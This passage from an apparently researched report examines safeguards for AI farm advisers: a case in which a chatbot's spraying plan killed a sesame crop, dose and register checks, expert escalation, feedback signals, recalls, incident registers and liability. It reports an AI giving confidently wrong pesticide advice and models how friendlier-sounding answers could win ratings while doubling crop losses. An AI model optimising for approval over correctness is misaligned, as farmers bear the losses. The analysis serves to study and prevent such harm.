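Wu's case shows one way LLM advice can destroy a crop. He had learned to trust the app on easier questions, which gave him no evidence of how good it was on herbicides. If surveyed on 9 July, he would have looked like an ideal user, because he used the app constantly, found it helpful and did what it recommended.

His question was also harder than it looked, because he wanted one drone-sprayed treatment for both weeds and insects. Every product had to be safe for sesame, effective against its target, compatible with the others and suitable for spraying over the crop. Even if a model got each of those 16 points right 98% of the time, independently, its whole plan would be correct only about 72% of the time (0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.72).

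The bad recommendation led to a total loss because the drone sprayed the whole field before the damage showed. If a farmer with a knapsack sprayer can cover 15 mu a day, he would have seen the sesame dying after the first day and stopped, having lost a tenth of the field. Wu could have limited his loss in the same way by spraying a small strip and waiting a day.

The case is less informative about advisers built for farmers. Wu's app was apparently a general one that drew on the open internet, while FarmerChat uses material that agronomists have checked. Checking should make this kind of mistake less common, though the Bengali test suggests some would remain. Wu also farmed on a larger scale than most smallholders. A family with one hectare would lose less money, but may have nothing else to live on.

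A single case can't show how often such losses happen. Estimating that would require knowing how many farmers followed herbicide advice from an AI and how many of them lost their crops, and neither figure is available. If one such loss in 1,000 reaches the news, the standard formula for rare events gives a range of about 25 to about 5,600 losses for one reported case. If one in ten reaches the news, the range is one to about 56. There is no good way to choose between these assumptions.

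The losses that do reach the news are also likely to resemble Wu's, which was large and sudden, with a cause that was clear within a day and a written record of the advice. A farmer who spoke to a voice service may have no record to show anyone. If the advice was to use too little fertiliser, she may never suspect there was anything to report.

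## What checks should stand between the model and the farmer?

The most useful checks on pesticide advice are fairly simple. Before answering, the service should ask which crop the farmer is growing and which product they have, look that product up in the national register, block any dose above the label's limit, and pass questions it can't settle to an agronomist. In a simulated test in Ghana, a system with similar checks followed local rules in 94% of cases, compared with 62% for the model alone. The test involved no real fields, so it is weak evidence that the checks protect farmers.

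### Seven checks in order

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications*, propose a sequence for handling high-risk farm questions. The service detects the risk, retrieves evidence and judges whether the evidence is sufficient. It then answers, refuses or escalates the question to a human expert, and keeps a log. They haven't tested the sequence. The table shows a slightly longer version.

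| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sort questions by risk | Questions about doses, mixtures or poisoning | Risky questions in harmless words, or ones the software misheard |
| Ask for missing facts | Advice for the wrong crop, growth stage or product | Facts nobody thought to ask about, and mistaken replies |
| Retrieve from approved documents | Many invented pests and treatments | Outdated documents, and claims the model adds to a good passage |
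| Match the product against the pesticide register | Banned products, and products not approved for the crop | Fake or repackaged products, and errors in the register |
| Limit the dose | A slipped decimal point | A permitted dose that the farmer applies over too small an area |
| Refuse or escalate | Questions the service knows it can't answer safely | Wrong answers that passed every earlier check |
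| State what is uncertain | Overconfidence about a known gap | Errors that nobody has detected |

The register check and the dose limit should be ordinary program code, not instructions to the language model. If the limit is 0.5 ml, code will always block an answer of 5 ml, while a model told to respect the limit will only usually do so.

### One herbicide question

In a hypothetical example with an invented product and label, a farmer asks by voice, "How much weedkiller do I put in my sprayer?"

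The service treats any question about a dose as high-risk. It repeats the question to the farmer, in case the speech software transcribed it wrongly, and asks for the missing facts. She says her young maize has four leaves and her sprayer holds 16 litres, and she sends a photograph of the bottle.

The service finds the product's label, which allows 1.5 litres per hectare, mixed with 200 litres of water, until the maize has six leaves. The register confirms that the product is legal for maize. The model then works out the dose:

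dose per tank = 1.5 litres × 16 / 200 = 0.12 litres, or 120 ml

If the model had written 1.2 litres by mistake, the dose limit would have blocked it, but the limit can't control how she sprays. If she walks slowly and uses 400 litres of water per hectare, she will apply 3 litres of weedkiller per hectare, twice the label dose, even if she measures every tank correctly. The answer should add that one tank must cover about 800 square metres, or a square of 28 paces by 28, which she can pace out herself before she starts.

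Now suppose she also has beans growing between the maize rows, and this weedkiller kills beans. If the service doesn't ask about other crops, every later check will pass, because the label is genuine, the register lists maize and the dose is right. She will then lose her beans. Asking "Is anything else growing in the plot or next to it?" would prevent this. The register check would then find no approval for beans, so the service should withhold the dose, suggest hoeing and offer to ask an agronomist about a product that is safe for both crops.

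The example also shows why several checks together can catch fewer dangerous answers than expected. Three checks that each miss one dangerous answer in five would together miss fewer than one in a hundred (0.2³ = 0.008) if their misses were unrelated, but they are often related. Here the retrieval, the register check and the dose limit all fail because nobody mentioned the beans.

Good wording can partly make up for a missing fact. It would be better to give this farmer a condition she can check: "This dose is only for maize growing alone. If there are beans in the plot, don't spray." For plant diseases, Li and colleagues similarly recommend giving the possible causes and how to tell them apart, instead of a firm diagnosis from a text description. A general warning that AI makes mistakes wouldn't have helped this farmer, and Wu, the sesame grower in Anhui, never noticed the warning in his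 app.

### How Digital Green reviews its training answers

Agronomists can also do some of the checking before any farmer asks a question. Digital Green trains its models partly on "golden answers" produced by its experts, a process Singh and colleagues describe.

The four reviewers have 5 to 10 years' experience in farm advice. They prioritize questions that farmers ask often, that are new or ambiguous, that the model answered with low confidence, or that earlier reviewers flagged. They score each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, clarity, tone, safety and relevance to the farmer's situation. Then they correct it, adding local details such as which pesticide products are approved in the area.

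Digital Green also checks the reviewers. Two of them independently score 20% of the answers, and if they differ by more than one point on any score, a senior agronomist decides. Another 10% of the queue consists of answers the team has already scored, which it scores again to see whether its standards have drifted. Reviewers exclude any answer that recommends a banned pesticide or leaves out required safety instructions.

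Reviewers agreed more than 90% of the time on quantities such as doses, and less often on choices such as organic or chemical treatment. High agreement on doses is reassuring, but reviewers who had all learned the same outdated dose would also agree.

Having experts review the most common questions is efficient, because about 20% of question types make up 70% of the volume, but it can miss rare, dangerous ones. Having them review low-confidence answers helps only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Digital Green could also have experts review every type of dangerous question, such as those about mixing products or treating poisoning, however few farmers ask it.

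This review covers only the answers a model learns from. A well-trained model can still produce an answer that no agronomist has seen, and Digital Green's own tests found a few that contradicted its experts.

### Checking each draft in Ghana

Pezego, an AI farm advice system in Ghana, builds checks into the live service. *Pezego-HITL* describes how the software looks up permitted products in a database, drafts a plan, and then audits it in a second step. The audit covers whether each chemical is registered, whether the dose suits the crop's growth stage, and whether a local ban applies, for example near a water source. An extension officer in the farmer's area then approves or edits the draft.

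The researchers tested the automated part on 1,240 simulated pest reports. The table shows the share of answers that met every rule and the time within which 95% of answers were ready.

| Set-up | GPT-5.4-nano | Small open model | Time, GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 62% | 44% | 8.4 s |
| With document search | 71% | 53% | 12.1 s |
| With database lookup | 83% | 68% | 14.8 s |
| With audit and rewriting | 89% | 79% | 28.6 s |
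| Full system, reusing approved answers | 94% | 86% | 12.9 s |

Both models improved most when they switched from searching documents to looking up products in a database. This is probably because a passage about armyworm may discuss a chemical without showing whether it is legal to use on maize in Ghana this year.

The full system was faster because it reused officer-approved answers in 739 cases (59.6%). It did this only when a new report matched an old one exactly on crop, pest and growth stage, and closely enough on location and description of the damage. Reuse saves officers' time, but it bypasses the automated audit. If Ghana bans a product in March, farmers could still receive an answer approved in January that recommends it. A deployer should check every reused answer against the current register, which takes a fraction of a second.

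The 94% comes from GPT-5.5-pro, the automated judge that failed to flag 3 of the 19 workshop drafts officers had corrected and wrongly flagged two good ones. With only 19 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 40%. The judge and the main model also come from the same company, so they may make some of the same mistakes about pesticides.

The main weakness is the simulation, which better judging wouldn't fix. The paper's sample report gives the pest, the number of larvae per plant, the maize's growth stage, the district and the forecast. A real farmer may say only that worms are eating her maize, and she may have misidentified the pest. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about two of the most likely failures, a wrong diagnosis and missing information. The researchers also chose how often similar cases came up, so the 59.6% reuse rate may not hold in the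 field.

The simulation doesn't show how much the officers add either, since they didn't review those answers. In a survey of the 30 officers in the pilot, 14 agreed that they had noticed the AI making a mistake or giving incorrect advice. The paper describes this as mistakes in nearly half of cases, but the survey counted officers who had noticed a mistake, which makes the result much less alarming.

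### How many experts would escalation take?

Suppose a service gets 10,000 questions a day and escalates 5% of them, and an agronomist spends three minutes on each:

expert time = 10,000 × 0.05 × 3 minutes = 1,500 minutes, or 25 hours a day

Staffing the queue takes five agronomists if each can spend six hours a day on it. The volume is realistic for a national service. Kisan e-Mitra, an Indian government chatbot, handles more than 8,000 questions a day, according to TelecomTalk's *Indian Government Deploys AI Technologies to Boost Farm Productivity and Support Farmers*.

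The other two figures are less certain. Three minutes may be enough to read and approve a draft, but not to call the farmer and ask about her beans. At ten minutes each, the same 500 questions would take 83 hours a day. The 5% figure is low if the deployer wants an expert to review every pest question. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* reports that pest and disease diagnosis is among the main uses of FarmerChat, and more than half of the questions to Avaaj Otalo were about pests. Escalating half of all questions, at three minutes each, would take 250 hours a day, or about 42 people.

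India may already have enough experts to take over queries from an LLM adviser. Kisan Sarathi, a government service that connects farmers with human advisers, has a network of 4,767 scientists and has handled 1.92 million queries since July 2021, according to IANS's *Kisan Sarathi connects nearly 3 crore farmers with digital advisory services* (2026). That is a little over 1,000 queries a day, or about 80 a year for each scientist. Another 500 a day would increase the load by half, which sounds manageable, although these scientists have other jobs and an expert on rice pests can't help much with a sick goat. According to a factsheet from the government's press office, PIB, the system routes each call to a relevant expert and stores the farmer's earlier queries. Handing a farmer over from an LLM adviser to an agronomist would require the same routing and records.

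Having an officer check every draft is harder to sustain. Officers in the Pezego pilot support about 1,480 farmers on average. If every farmer sent one report a month, an officer would get about 49 a day, which is two and a half hours' work at three minutes each. Reusing answers at the rate in the simulation would cut this to about an hour. An officer with a long queue may also start approving drafts without reading them. The deployer could test for this by occasionally adding a draft with a known error to the queue and blocking it from reaching a farmer even if the officer approves it.

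### When waiting does more harm

Escalation delays advice, and a farmer with armyworm may not have much time. In the pilot's surveys, 70% of officers said that before they had the app, they usually took 2 to 24 hours to give a pest recommendation. Of the 36 farmers surveyed, 14 had usually received a recommendation the same day and 12 within two days. The other 10 had waited longer or never got help.

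Whether to wait depends on how fast the pest is spreading. For illustration, suppose an instant answer is wrong 10% of the time, an agronomist's answer is wrong 2% of the time, and a wrong answer costs the farmer 30% of her crop. The agronomist's answer then saves her

(0.10 − 0.02) × 30% = 2.4% of the crop

on average. If the pest destroys 1% of the crop a day, she should wait a day for the agronomist. If it destroys 5% a day, she is better off with the instant answer.

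An outbreak also makes the queue longer. If questions triple to 30,000 a day and the share needing an expert rises to 20%, the experts' work grows from 25 hours a day to 300. But most of those farmers ask nearly the same question. An agronomist can approve one answer for armyworm on young maize in a particular district, and the service can send it to everyone whose crop, growth stage and product match. This is the best argument for reusing answers as Pezego does, though a mistake in the shared answer would reach all of them.

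While the farmer waits, the service can explain how to confirm that the pest is armyworm and suggest picking off caterpillars by hand, leaving only the product and dose for the agronomist. A family with a poisoned child shouldn't have to wait in a queue, so the service needs an emergency message that doctors have written in advance, telling the family to go to a clinic and take the container with them.

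### When refusing does more harm

When the model refuses to answer, the farmer still has weeds or caterpillars, even if the refusal looks safe in the deployer's records. Of the 36 Ghanaian farmers, 24 said that before using Pezego they had bought sprays from a local shop without advice.

Suppose 1,000 farmers ask the adviser for a dose and it would get 10% of them wrong. If it answers, 100 farmers get a wrong dose. If it refuses, and two-thirds of the farmers go to shops that get half the doses wrong, as sellers in the Andes did, about 330 get a wrong dose. On these assumptions, refusing leads to fewer wrong doses only if the adviser is wrong more than a third of the time.

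This comparison treats all wrong doses as equally bad, but a tenfold overdose is far worse than a dose that is slightly too high. A hard limit should block most extreme doses, so a service with such a limit has a better case for answering.

Refusal makes more sense in narrower cases, such as a banned product, a dose above the label's limit, or a mixture that no approved document covers. Li and colleagues also say a model should not recommend "off-label dosage or unclear mixtures". A rule that strict will leave some farmers without advice, because labels often omit minor crops. Their questions should go to an agronomist if possible.

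Even when the service refuses a request, it should prepare the farmer to buy from a shop. It can tell her to insist on a sealed container whose label lists her crop, and to send a photograph of the label before opening the container.

### What India requires of Bharat-VISTAAR

The Indian government's published safeguards for Bharat-VISTAAR mostly concern its sources and farmers' data. A junior agriculture minister told parliament in a written reply that the service draws on material from the Indian Council of Agricultural Research, complies with the data protection law, follows official cybersecurity guidelines and undergoes periodic security audits (Tech Observer, *Centre Launches AI-Powered Bharat-VISTAAR Platform for Farmers*).

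These are sensible requirements, but a security audit wouldn't find a dose that is ten times too high. The reported reply doesn't mention a dose limit, a register check or a rule for bringing in an agronomist. The service may have all of these, but farmers and outside researchers can't tell from the reply. These checks matter because the service covers pest management as well as weather and subsidies, according to the agriculture minister's remarks in The Secretariat's *AI In Agriculture*.

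An earlier design, described in slides by Namita Singh, made organisations called network orchestrators responsible for "content quality control, verification, and stewardship". That would help keep bad documents out, but it wouldn't catch the model's mistakes in interpreting good ones.

Vikaspedia's *Bharat-VISTAAR* explains that private developers can build applications on government databases. A dose limit inside the government's chatbot wouldn't protect someone using a private app. The government could include each product's maximum dose in the data it shares and require every app to enforce that limit as a condition of access.

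The service may also let farmers reach human experts. Firstpost, citing India Today, reports that a Wadhwani AI chatbot will connect farmers to the Kisan Call Centre, the government's helpline. That could work well if the person answering can see what the AI has already told the farmer.

Each new language will need its own testing. Bharat-VISTAAR started in Hindi and English, and in November 2026 the Telangana state government moved to offer it in Telugu, according to Andhrajyothy's *ఏఐ ఆధారిత వ్యవసాయ సేవలకు ‘భారత్‌ విస్తార్‌’* (2026). In the tests on FarmerChat recordings, speech software often transcribed Telugu incorrectly, and a dose check that works in Hindi won't help if the Telugu version looks up the wrong crop.

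Sharma and Dhull (2026), in *Generative AI and Chatbot-Based Advisory Systems in Agricultural Extension*, found that the literature broadly favours human oversight of high-stakes advice, but few studies specify which kinds of advice a person should approve before it reaches a farmer. That gives governments little to copy. India's government could learn from its own services, but IndiAgri's *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers, but Centre yet to assess impact* (2026) reports that, as of July 2026, it had not comprehensively assessed the effects of AI on farming.

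### Testing more than the model

A deployer who tests only the language model can easily overlook checks like these. *Beyond the model* (Kpodo, R and colleagues, 2026), a post published by the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), describes a proposal, made in an IFPRI webinar, to evaluate AI farm advisers at three levels. The post gives its authors' opinions, so it isn't an IFPRI standard.

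| Level | What evaluators examine | Test for the herbicide question |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reasoning and factual accuracy | Does the model calculate 120 ml when it has all the facts? |
| System | Relevance, usefulness and the farmer's experience | Does the service ask about the beans, and does she understand the answer? |
| Process | Governance, risk control and the role of human experts | Who updates the register, and who answers escalated questions? |

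The post's example of a system-level problem comes from PxD. Users of one of its apps had trouble finding the temperature, price and language functions because they tapped the words instead of the icons beside them. No test of the model's accuracy would have revealed this problem, which may keep some farmers from asking the model a question at all.

The process level needs more work. The post says this level covers risk control and human experts, but mostly discusses whether women and other groups benefit equally. That is important, but it doesn't show whether escalation works. The post's example of a process-level test is PxD's check of an app's stability and error handling. In PxD's *Evaluating AI for Learning*, the matching part of the framework appears to be "System Assessment", so the two schemes don't match exactly.

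The proposal also sets no pass marks. A deployer could set its own for escalation, such as requiring an agronomist to answer 95% of urgent questions within two hours. It could test this by sending a practice question on a Sunday evening in armyworm season and timing the reply.

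## How would a provider learn that its advice had failed?

A provider would usually have to ask farmers what happened, because the ratings they give an answer reveal little about whether it worked. The best approach is probably to phone a sample of farmers once the advice has had time to work, including farmers who have stopped using the service. In a trial in Pakistan, a phone service that collected livestock breeding results this way seems to have raised breeding success rates from 68% to 85%, though the estimate is imprecise.

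### Why a thumbs-up button doesn't work

A farmer who presses a thumbs-up button usually does so within minutes of getting the answer, before she has bought the pesticide or seen what it does to her crop. The button is useful for catching speech recognition errors, because she can tell whether the answer fits her question, but she can't yet tell whether the dose was right.

An experiment with about 600 cotton farmers in Gujarat suggests that early opinions of advice depend on presentation. PxD showed farmers soil health cards, which recommend fertiliser doses. Half the cards recommended more fertiliser than local farmers typically use and half recommended less, and PxD found no difference in farmers' trust. But farmers were 11 percentage points more likely to trust a card fully if an agronomist explained it, and 5 to 7 points more likely if a recording or video did. Both sets of doses were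 plausible for the local soil, so the lack of a difference doesn't show that farmers miss bad advice. Still, a good explanation would presumably make a wrong dose more convincing too.

Farmers also rate advice generously. *Feedback Matters* (Jones and Kondylis, 2016) cites a study of farm extension in Ethiopia in which more than 90% of the farmers who received advice were "very satisfied", although only 8% of them had adopted any new practice or input in two years.

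Asking for the rating after harvest would fix the timing, but farmers who lost a crop may have left the service by then, and those who stayed may blame the rain or pests. Some farmers also make up their minds early and don't revise their opinions much. *Demand and supply factors constraining the emergence and sustainability of an efficient seed system* (Van Campenhout, Nabwire and colleagues, 2022) cites research on hybrid rice in which 40% of farmers relied on first impressions.

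Even honest and well-informed ratings can go up while harm increases. This could happen if a deployer rewrote its pesticide answers to sound friendlier and more definite, and the new version made dangerous mistakes more often.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers who ask for a dose | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Thumbs-up on the day | 700 | 850 |
| Farmers who lose a crop because of the answer | 20 | 40 |
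| Thumbs-up if all those farmers withdrew theirs | 680 | 810 |

The approval rate rises from 70% to 85% while the losses double. The last row shows the approval rates if every farmer who lost a crop had pressed thumbs-up, later worked out that the advice was to blame, and changed her vote. The new version still has the higher rate, 81% to 68%. As with average yields, the deployer has to count serious losses separately.

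### Seven better signals

| Method | What it can detect | Delay | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden test questions | Known mistakes, and new versions that do worse | Hours | Agronomists' time to write and update them |
| Photographs of treated fields | Scorched or dying crops | Days | Someone to examine the pictures |
| Clusters of similar complaints | One bad answer that reached many farmers | Days to weeks | A searchable log |
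| Reports from clinics and extension agents | Poisonings and ruined crops, including among former users | Days to months | Training, and a person to take the reports |
| Purchase records | Wrong or banned products, and extra spraying | Weeks | Agreements with shops, and perhaps discount coupons |
| Follow-up calls after harvest | Losses, and advice that farmers couldn't use | Months | About 10 minutes of an interviewer's time per farmer |
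| Randomised comparison of two versions | Average differences too small for any farmer to notice | A season or more | Hundreds or thousands of farmers, and a good measure of harvests |

Hidden test questions work like the audit of Andean pesticide shops, in which researchers posed as customers. The deployer's staff phone the service posing as farmers and compare its answers with the agronomists'. The team that adjusts the model shouldn't see the questions, or it may fix only the answers to those. This is the cheapest check on the list, and deployers could run it every night. The check can't reveal a problem that nobody thought to test for, such as beans growing among the maize.

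Photographs are best for detecting fast, visible damage. If an app had asked Wu, the farmer in Anhui, for a picture the day after he sprayed, the picture would have shown dying sesame. It would have come too late to save his crop, but it might have helped protect the next farmer's. A picture won't show that a farmer used slightly too little fertiliser, and farmers without smartphones can't send one.

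Purchase records are a useful check on what farmers say, since farmers in the lime trials reported more purchases than the shops recorded. Extension agents and nurses can detect harm to people who have deleted the app, which no app can do. A nurse treating someone for pesticide poisoning could ask where the advice on spraying came from.

Follow-up calls can be short. In its fall armyworm programme in Zambia, PxD asked farmers up to four questions about what they had done, depending on whether they had seen the pest and used pesticide. At 10 minutes each, 3,000 calls would take 500 hours.

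It is harder to tell whether losses came from bad advice or bad luck. Suppose 10% of farmers lose most of a crop in an ordinary year, and one wrong answer about a herbicide destroys the crops of half the farmers who follow it. If the provider calls farmers at random, it will reach few who got that answer, and their losses will be hard to distinguish from the many caused by drought. If it calls 30 farmers who all followed the same answer, it should expect about 3 losses if the answer was sound and 16 or 17 if it was wrong. The chance of 8 or more losses from bad luck alone is under 1%.

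This works only if the log records who received which answer. A deployer that checks 1,000 kinds of answer this way will get about eight false alarms, and more if the 30 farmers live in one valley and share its weather. The deployer should therefore respond to an alarm by sending an agronomist, who can compare a farmer's field with those of neighbours who got different advice.

### Tests between versions

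PxD's registry of experiments shows what a provider can learn from quick tests. One test among coffee growers in Karnataka compares advice written by PxD's agronomists with advice from PaddyAI, an AI system that agronomists guide and control. Farmers randomly get human-written advice in a human voice, AI-written advice in an AI voice, or AI-written advice in a human voice, once a week for seven weeks. In early results, farmers listened to 1.3 percentage points more of each call when both the advice and the voice came from AI.

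This is good evidence that the AI voice doesn't put farmers off, which was one of PxD's questions. But a farmer can listen to the end of a call that recommends the wrong dose, so finishing a call doesn't show that the advice was right.

PxD also tested six ways of phoning farmers in Odisha to enrol them in its service. Every other day it called a new batch of 600 numbers, assigning more of them to the methods that had worked best so far. After 17 batches, it estimated a 75% chance that the best method was a call at 10 a.m. with a text message an hour before. About 19% of farmers called that way completed enrolment.

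PxD could adjust so quickly because it knew by the next day whether a farmer had enrolled. If it had needed to wait for a harvest each time, 17 rounds would have taken more than eight years at two harvests a year. A deployer could run the same procedure on thumbs-up ratings, which arrive immediately, but in the example above that would steadily move farmers to the version that ruins twice as many crops.

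A provider can learn sooner whether its advice has failed by measuring crops during the season. In 2024, PxD ran a trial in Maharashtra with 1,253 cotton growers, some of whom got a leaf colour chart, a plastic strip that helps farmers judge whether a crop needs nitrogen. Staff visited the fields about 55 and 75 days after sowing and measured the leaves with a chlorophyll meter for an objective sign of whether the crop had enough nitrogen. The trial's phone messages went out in June and July 2024, but the yield survey didn't finish until June 2025.

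Even after harvest, a provider may not be able to tell whether its advice raised or lowered yields. In an earlier pilot in Gujarat, farmers with the chart reported 11% higher yields than farmers without it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant in a sample of 830 farmers in 32 villages. PxD hadn't designed the pilot to detect such effects. A provider with the same data could just as easily have missed an 11% loss.

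### Livestock breeding in Pakistan

The most encouraging experiment on feedback concerns the artificial insemination of cows and buffalo. Farmers in Punjab can't judge the vet's technique or the quality of the semen. They learn whether the animal is pregnant about two months later, and even a well-performed insemination sometimes fails. Farmers asking about pesticide have much the same difficulty judging the advice they get.

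For *No bulls*, Hasanain, Khan and Rezaee (2023) set up a call centre in one district. Government vets recorded each visit on a smartphone. The call centre phoned the farmer the next day to ask what she had paid, and again after 60 days to ask whether the animal was pregnant. From October 2014, a randomly chosen group of farmers also heard the success rates and prices of the best-performing government vets within three kilometres.

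Early ratings can miss poor results. In the next-day calls, farmers rated their satisfaction with the service at about 4.2 out of 5, yet only 68% of the inseminations succeeded, when 85% to 90% was possible with the training and equipment available. Farmers' guesses about their own vet's success rate did not correlate with the true rate.

Among farmers who received the information, success rose by 17 percentage points, to about 85%, and prices didn't rise. The estimated gain in success comes from 143 visits to 112 farmers and is significant only at the 10% level, with a 95% interval from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 36. Hasanain and colleagues found a similar gain in a second sample, but it included only farmers who chose to return to a government vet, which makes the comparison less reliable.

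Farmers who heard the success rates also ended up with much more accurate beliefs about their vets, although the difference from the control group was not quite statistically significant. Calibrated trust would require something similar of an LLM adviser. The call centre could work out the success rates, which no farmer could have done alone, because it pooled hundreds of farmers' results.

The farmers didn't switch vets, so Hasanain and colleagues conclude that the existing vets tried harder. Government vets keep their salaries regardless, but they also charge for each visit and didn't want to lose those fees. Showing farmers a language model's success rate won't improve its advice unless somebody at the deployer fixes it, and a free service loses no fee when a farmer leaves. Funders could create a similar incentive by asking for success rates after harvest instead of user numbers.

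The call centre also asked a simple question, "Is she pregnant?", which has a clear answer. Agrilinks' *Yelp for Smallholder Farmers* reports that Rezaee considers this simplicity one of the main reasons the service worked. A deployer could ask "Did the crop survive the spraying?" but has no equally simple question to ask about a fertiliser dose.

### Seed dealers in Uganda

A larger trial in Uganda relied on farmers' opinions. Miehe, Sparrow and colleagues (2023), in *The (Perceived) Quality of Agricultural Technology and Its Adoption*, grouped 348 input dealers into 130 local areas and randomly chose which areas would get a rating system. After harvest, when they had seen the seed grow, farmers in those areas rated each dealer's maize seed from one to five stars on qualities such as germination and yield. The researchers sent out the average scores before the next planting.

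Van Campenhout and colleagues, who ran the same trial, estimate that rated dealers had roughly 36% more maize seed customers per day. Farmers in the rated dealers' areas used more improved seed and reported larger harvests after two seasons. But there was no clear improvement in how dealers stored and handled seed, or in its moisture content, which affects whether it goes mouldy.

IFPRI's *What changed when Ugandan farmers rated input quality and local vendor services*, an early account of the project, took rising ratings as a sign that dealers were selling better goods. A later summary, the University of Antwerp's *The (perceived) quality of agricultural technology and its adoption*, reports that dealers put more effort into customer service and signalling quality but didn't change the practices most likely to improve the seed. Farmers came to think better of the seed and bought more of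 it.

Farmers' increased confidence seems to have turned out well, presumably because much of the seed was already better than they believed. If the product had been bad, the same increase would have done harm. The system was also better suited to encouraging buyers than to warning them, since its messages described seed as "okay", "good", "very good" or "excellent", and a score of 4.0 out of 5 counted as excellent. An LLM adviser's ratings could likewise improve because of a warmer voice and quicker replies, without any change in the doses it recommends.

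### Being asked for an opinion in Rwanda

Simply asking for feedback can make a service more popular. Jones and Kondylis studied 180 groups of One Acre Fund clients in Rwanda. Some groups got a logbook for comments at any time, some filled in a scorecard about their training every three months, and some did both. Of the groups with neither, 88% lost at least one member by the following year. A logbook or scorecard alone cut that by 29 to 44 percentage points. It also raised the chance that a group gained a new member by 26 to 28 points, from 8%.

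These estimates are rough because only 24 groups had neither tool. Field staff didn't work noticeably harder when they knew about the scorecards, and Jones and Kondylis found no gain in farmers' knowledge or yields. They concluded that farmers liked being treated with respect. The published version, *Does feedback matter?* (Jones and Kondylis, 2018), emphasizes farmers' control over the service.

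A feedback button on an LLM adviser could therefore keep farmers loyal even if nobody reads what they send. The deployer would see fewer farmers leaving and might conclude that the advice had improved. Jones and Kondylis also warn that asking for feedback can backfire if the provider doesn't take it seriously.

### Recalling a wrong answer

Once a deployer finds a dangerous answer, it should stop the service from giving it again and warn everyone who has already received it. The longer it takes to find the mistake, the more farmers will have acted on it. Suppose 200 farmers a day get the same wrong dose and each sprays three days later. If the deployer finds the mistake after 10 days, 1,400 farmers have already sprayed and 600 can still be warned in time. If it finds out from calls after harvest, on day 90, 17,400 have already sprayed and still only 600 can be warned in time.

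Searching the log for the exact wording of a piece of bad advice would miss most of the farmers who received it, because an LLM words each answer differently. The log should therefore record the crop, product and dose in separate fields, along with the farmer's question as the software transcribed it, any passages the model retrieved, and the model version. Without the version, an engineer can't tell whether an error came from an old model or is still happening. The log also holds phone numbers and details of people's farms, so the deployer needs to limit who can read it.

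If the mistake came from an outdated manual, staff can replace the manual the same day. If a fine-tuned model produced it without a source document, staff have to retrain the model, which takes longer, but they can block that dose for that product in the meantime. The deployer also has to delete any stored copies of the wrong answer that the service might reuse, and add the question to its hidden tests in several wordings and every language.

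One phone call won't reach everybody. In the Gujarat pilot, farmers picked up between 60% and 85% of PxD's calls about the colour chart, depending on how they had received the chart. A deployer should call more than once, also send a text, and tell extension agents and local shops. The message should name the product, tell farmers not to use the earlier dose, and explain what to do if they have already sprayed. Admitting a mistake will probably reduce farmers' trust in the service somewhat, but those who get the warning have good reason to trust it less on that subject.

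### Who would keep a shared register?

Advice services would learn more by pooling their incident reports, especially if they use the same model. Suppose a flaw in that model ruins an average of one crop per 100,000 questions, and five services each answer 100,000 questions in a season. Each service has a 37% chance of seeing no cases, and one that sees a single case may well put it down to bad luck. A register shared by all five would contain five cases on average.

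The existing public registers cover AI of every kind and depend heavily on the news. The AI Incident Database entry on Wu's sesame lists three news reports, one of them dated 9 August, 30 days after the incident. Wu had gone to a journalist for help, and a farmer who doesn't do so is unlikely to appear in a register.

The database does accept cases that haven't been reported elsewhere, as "variants" of a known incident, if they share its causes, harms and AI system. But the AI system in Wu's case is still unconfirmed, so another farmer whose sesame died couldn't show that the same system was involved.

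In the OECD monitor's entry, the case is listed under agriculture and economic harm, and the people affected are listed as "consumers". That may be enough for counting AI incidents worldwide, but an agronomist at another service would need to know the crop and its growth stage, the product, the dose, the exact question and answer, and the model version. The register would also need the number of farmers who received similar advice, because five ruined crops among 50 farmers is a much higher failure rate than five among 50,000.

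The OECD monitor distinguishes incidents, where harm has happened, from hazards, where it could have. A farm register should record both. If the model recommends an overdose and an extension officer catches it before anyone sprays, the error is as informative about the model as one that kills a crop, and a deployer will probably be more willing to report it.

The national pesticide regulator would be a natural host for reports of failed advice, since it already keeps the list of legal products and could warn shops as well as farmers. But where the government runs the adviser itself, as in India, a regulator may hesitate to publicise the government's mistakes. A university or an international research centre would be more independent but couldn't force anyone to report. As a compromise, the regulator could require the reports and an outside body could publish them without farmers' names. Extension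 agents and clinics should be able to file reports directly, because a deployer may never hear from the farmers its advice has harmed most.

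## Who answers for the loss when AI advice is wrong?

For now, the farmer will usually bear the loss. To recover any money, she would have to prove that somebody was careless or that the AI adviser was a defective product, and also that the advice, not the weather, ruined her crop. A Chinese court has ruled that people misled by a general chatbot must prove carelessness. New European Union rules remove that requirement for defective software, but they don't cover damage to property used only for business, which probably includes a crop grown for sale.

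### Five parties to a wrong dose

| Party | How it could cause a wrong dose | Its likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model misreads a good passage or invents a figure | It built a general model, and the deployer chose to use it for pesticides |
| Deployer | The service has no dose limit, or doesn't ask about the crop | It warned users that answers could be wrong |
| Source of the content | The manual is out of date | It wrote the manual for trained agronomists |
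| Input seller | The shop has repackaged a product of a different strength | The farmer asked for the product by name |
| Farmer | She walks too slowly and applies twice the dose | She followed the instructions she got |

The deployer is usually the best party to claim against. It chose the model, the documents and the checks, and it could have blocked the wrong dose before the farmer heard it. The farmer probably also knows the deployer's name. The developer may have far more money, but it is often in another country, and the farmer may not be able to find out who it is. For example, nobody has publicly confirmed which model wrote the spraying plan for Wu, the sesame grower in Anhui.

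### What the farmer has to prove

A farmer who sues for carelessness generally has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and failed in it, that the failure caused her loss, and how much she lost. Under strict liability, she has to prove a defect instead of carelessness, but she still has to prove that the defect caused her loss and how much she lost.

A duty of care is easiest to establish against the deployer of a service built for farmers, because the deployer invites farmers to rely on it. The developer of a general model can argue that it never offered farm advice.

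To show carelessness, the farmer needs to know what the service told her and what checks it had. A farmer who asked by voice probably has no copy of the answer, and the deployer has little reason to hand over its logs.

Causation is often the hardest part. Courts in many countries, including India and Kenya, ask whether the defendant's mistake more likely than not caused the loss. If the only evidence is how often crops fail, the calculation is

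chance that the advice caused the loss = (risk with the advice − risk without it) / risk with the advice

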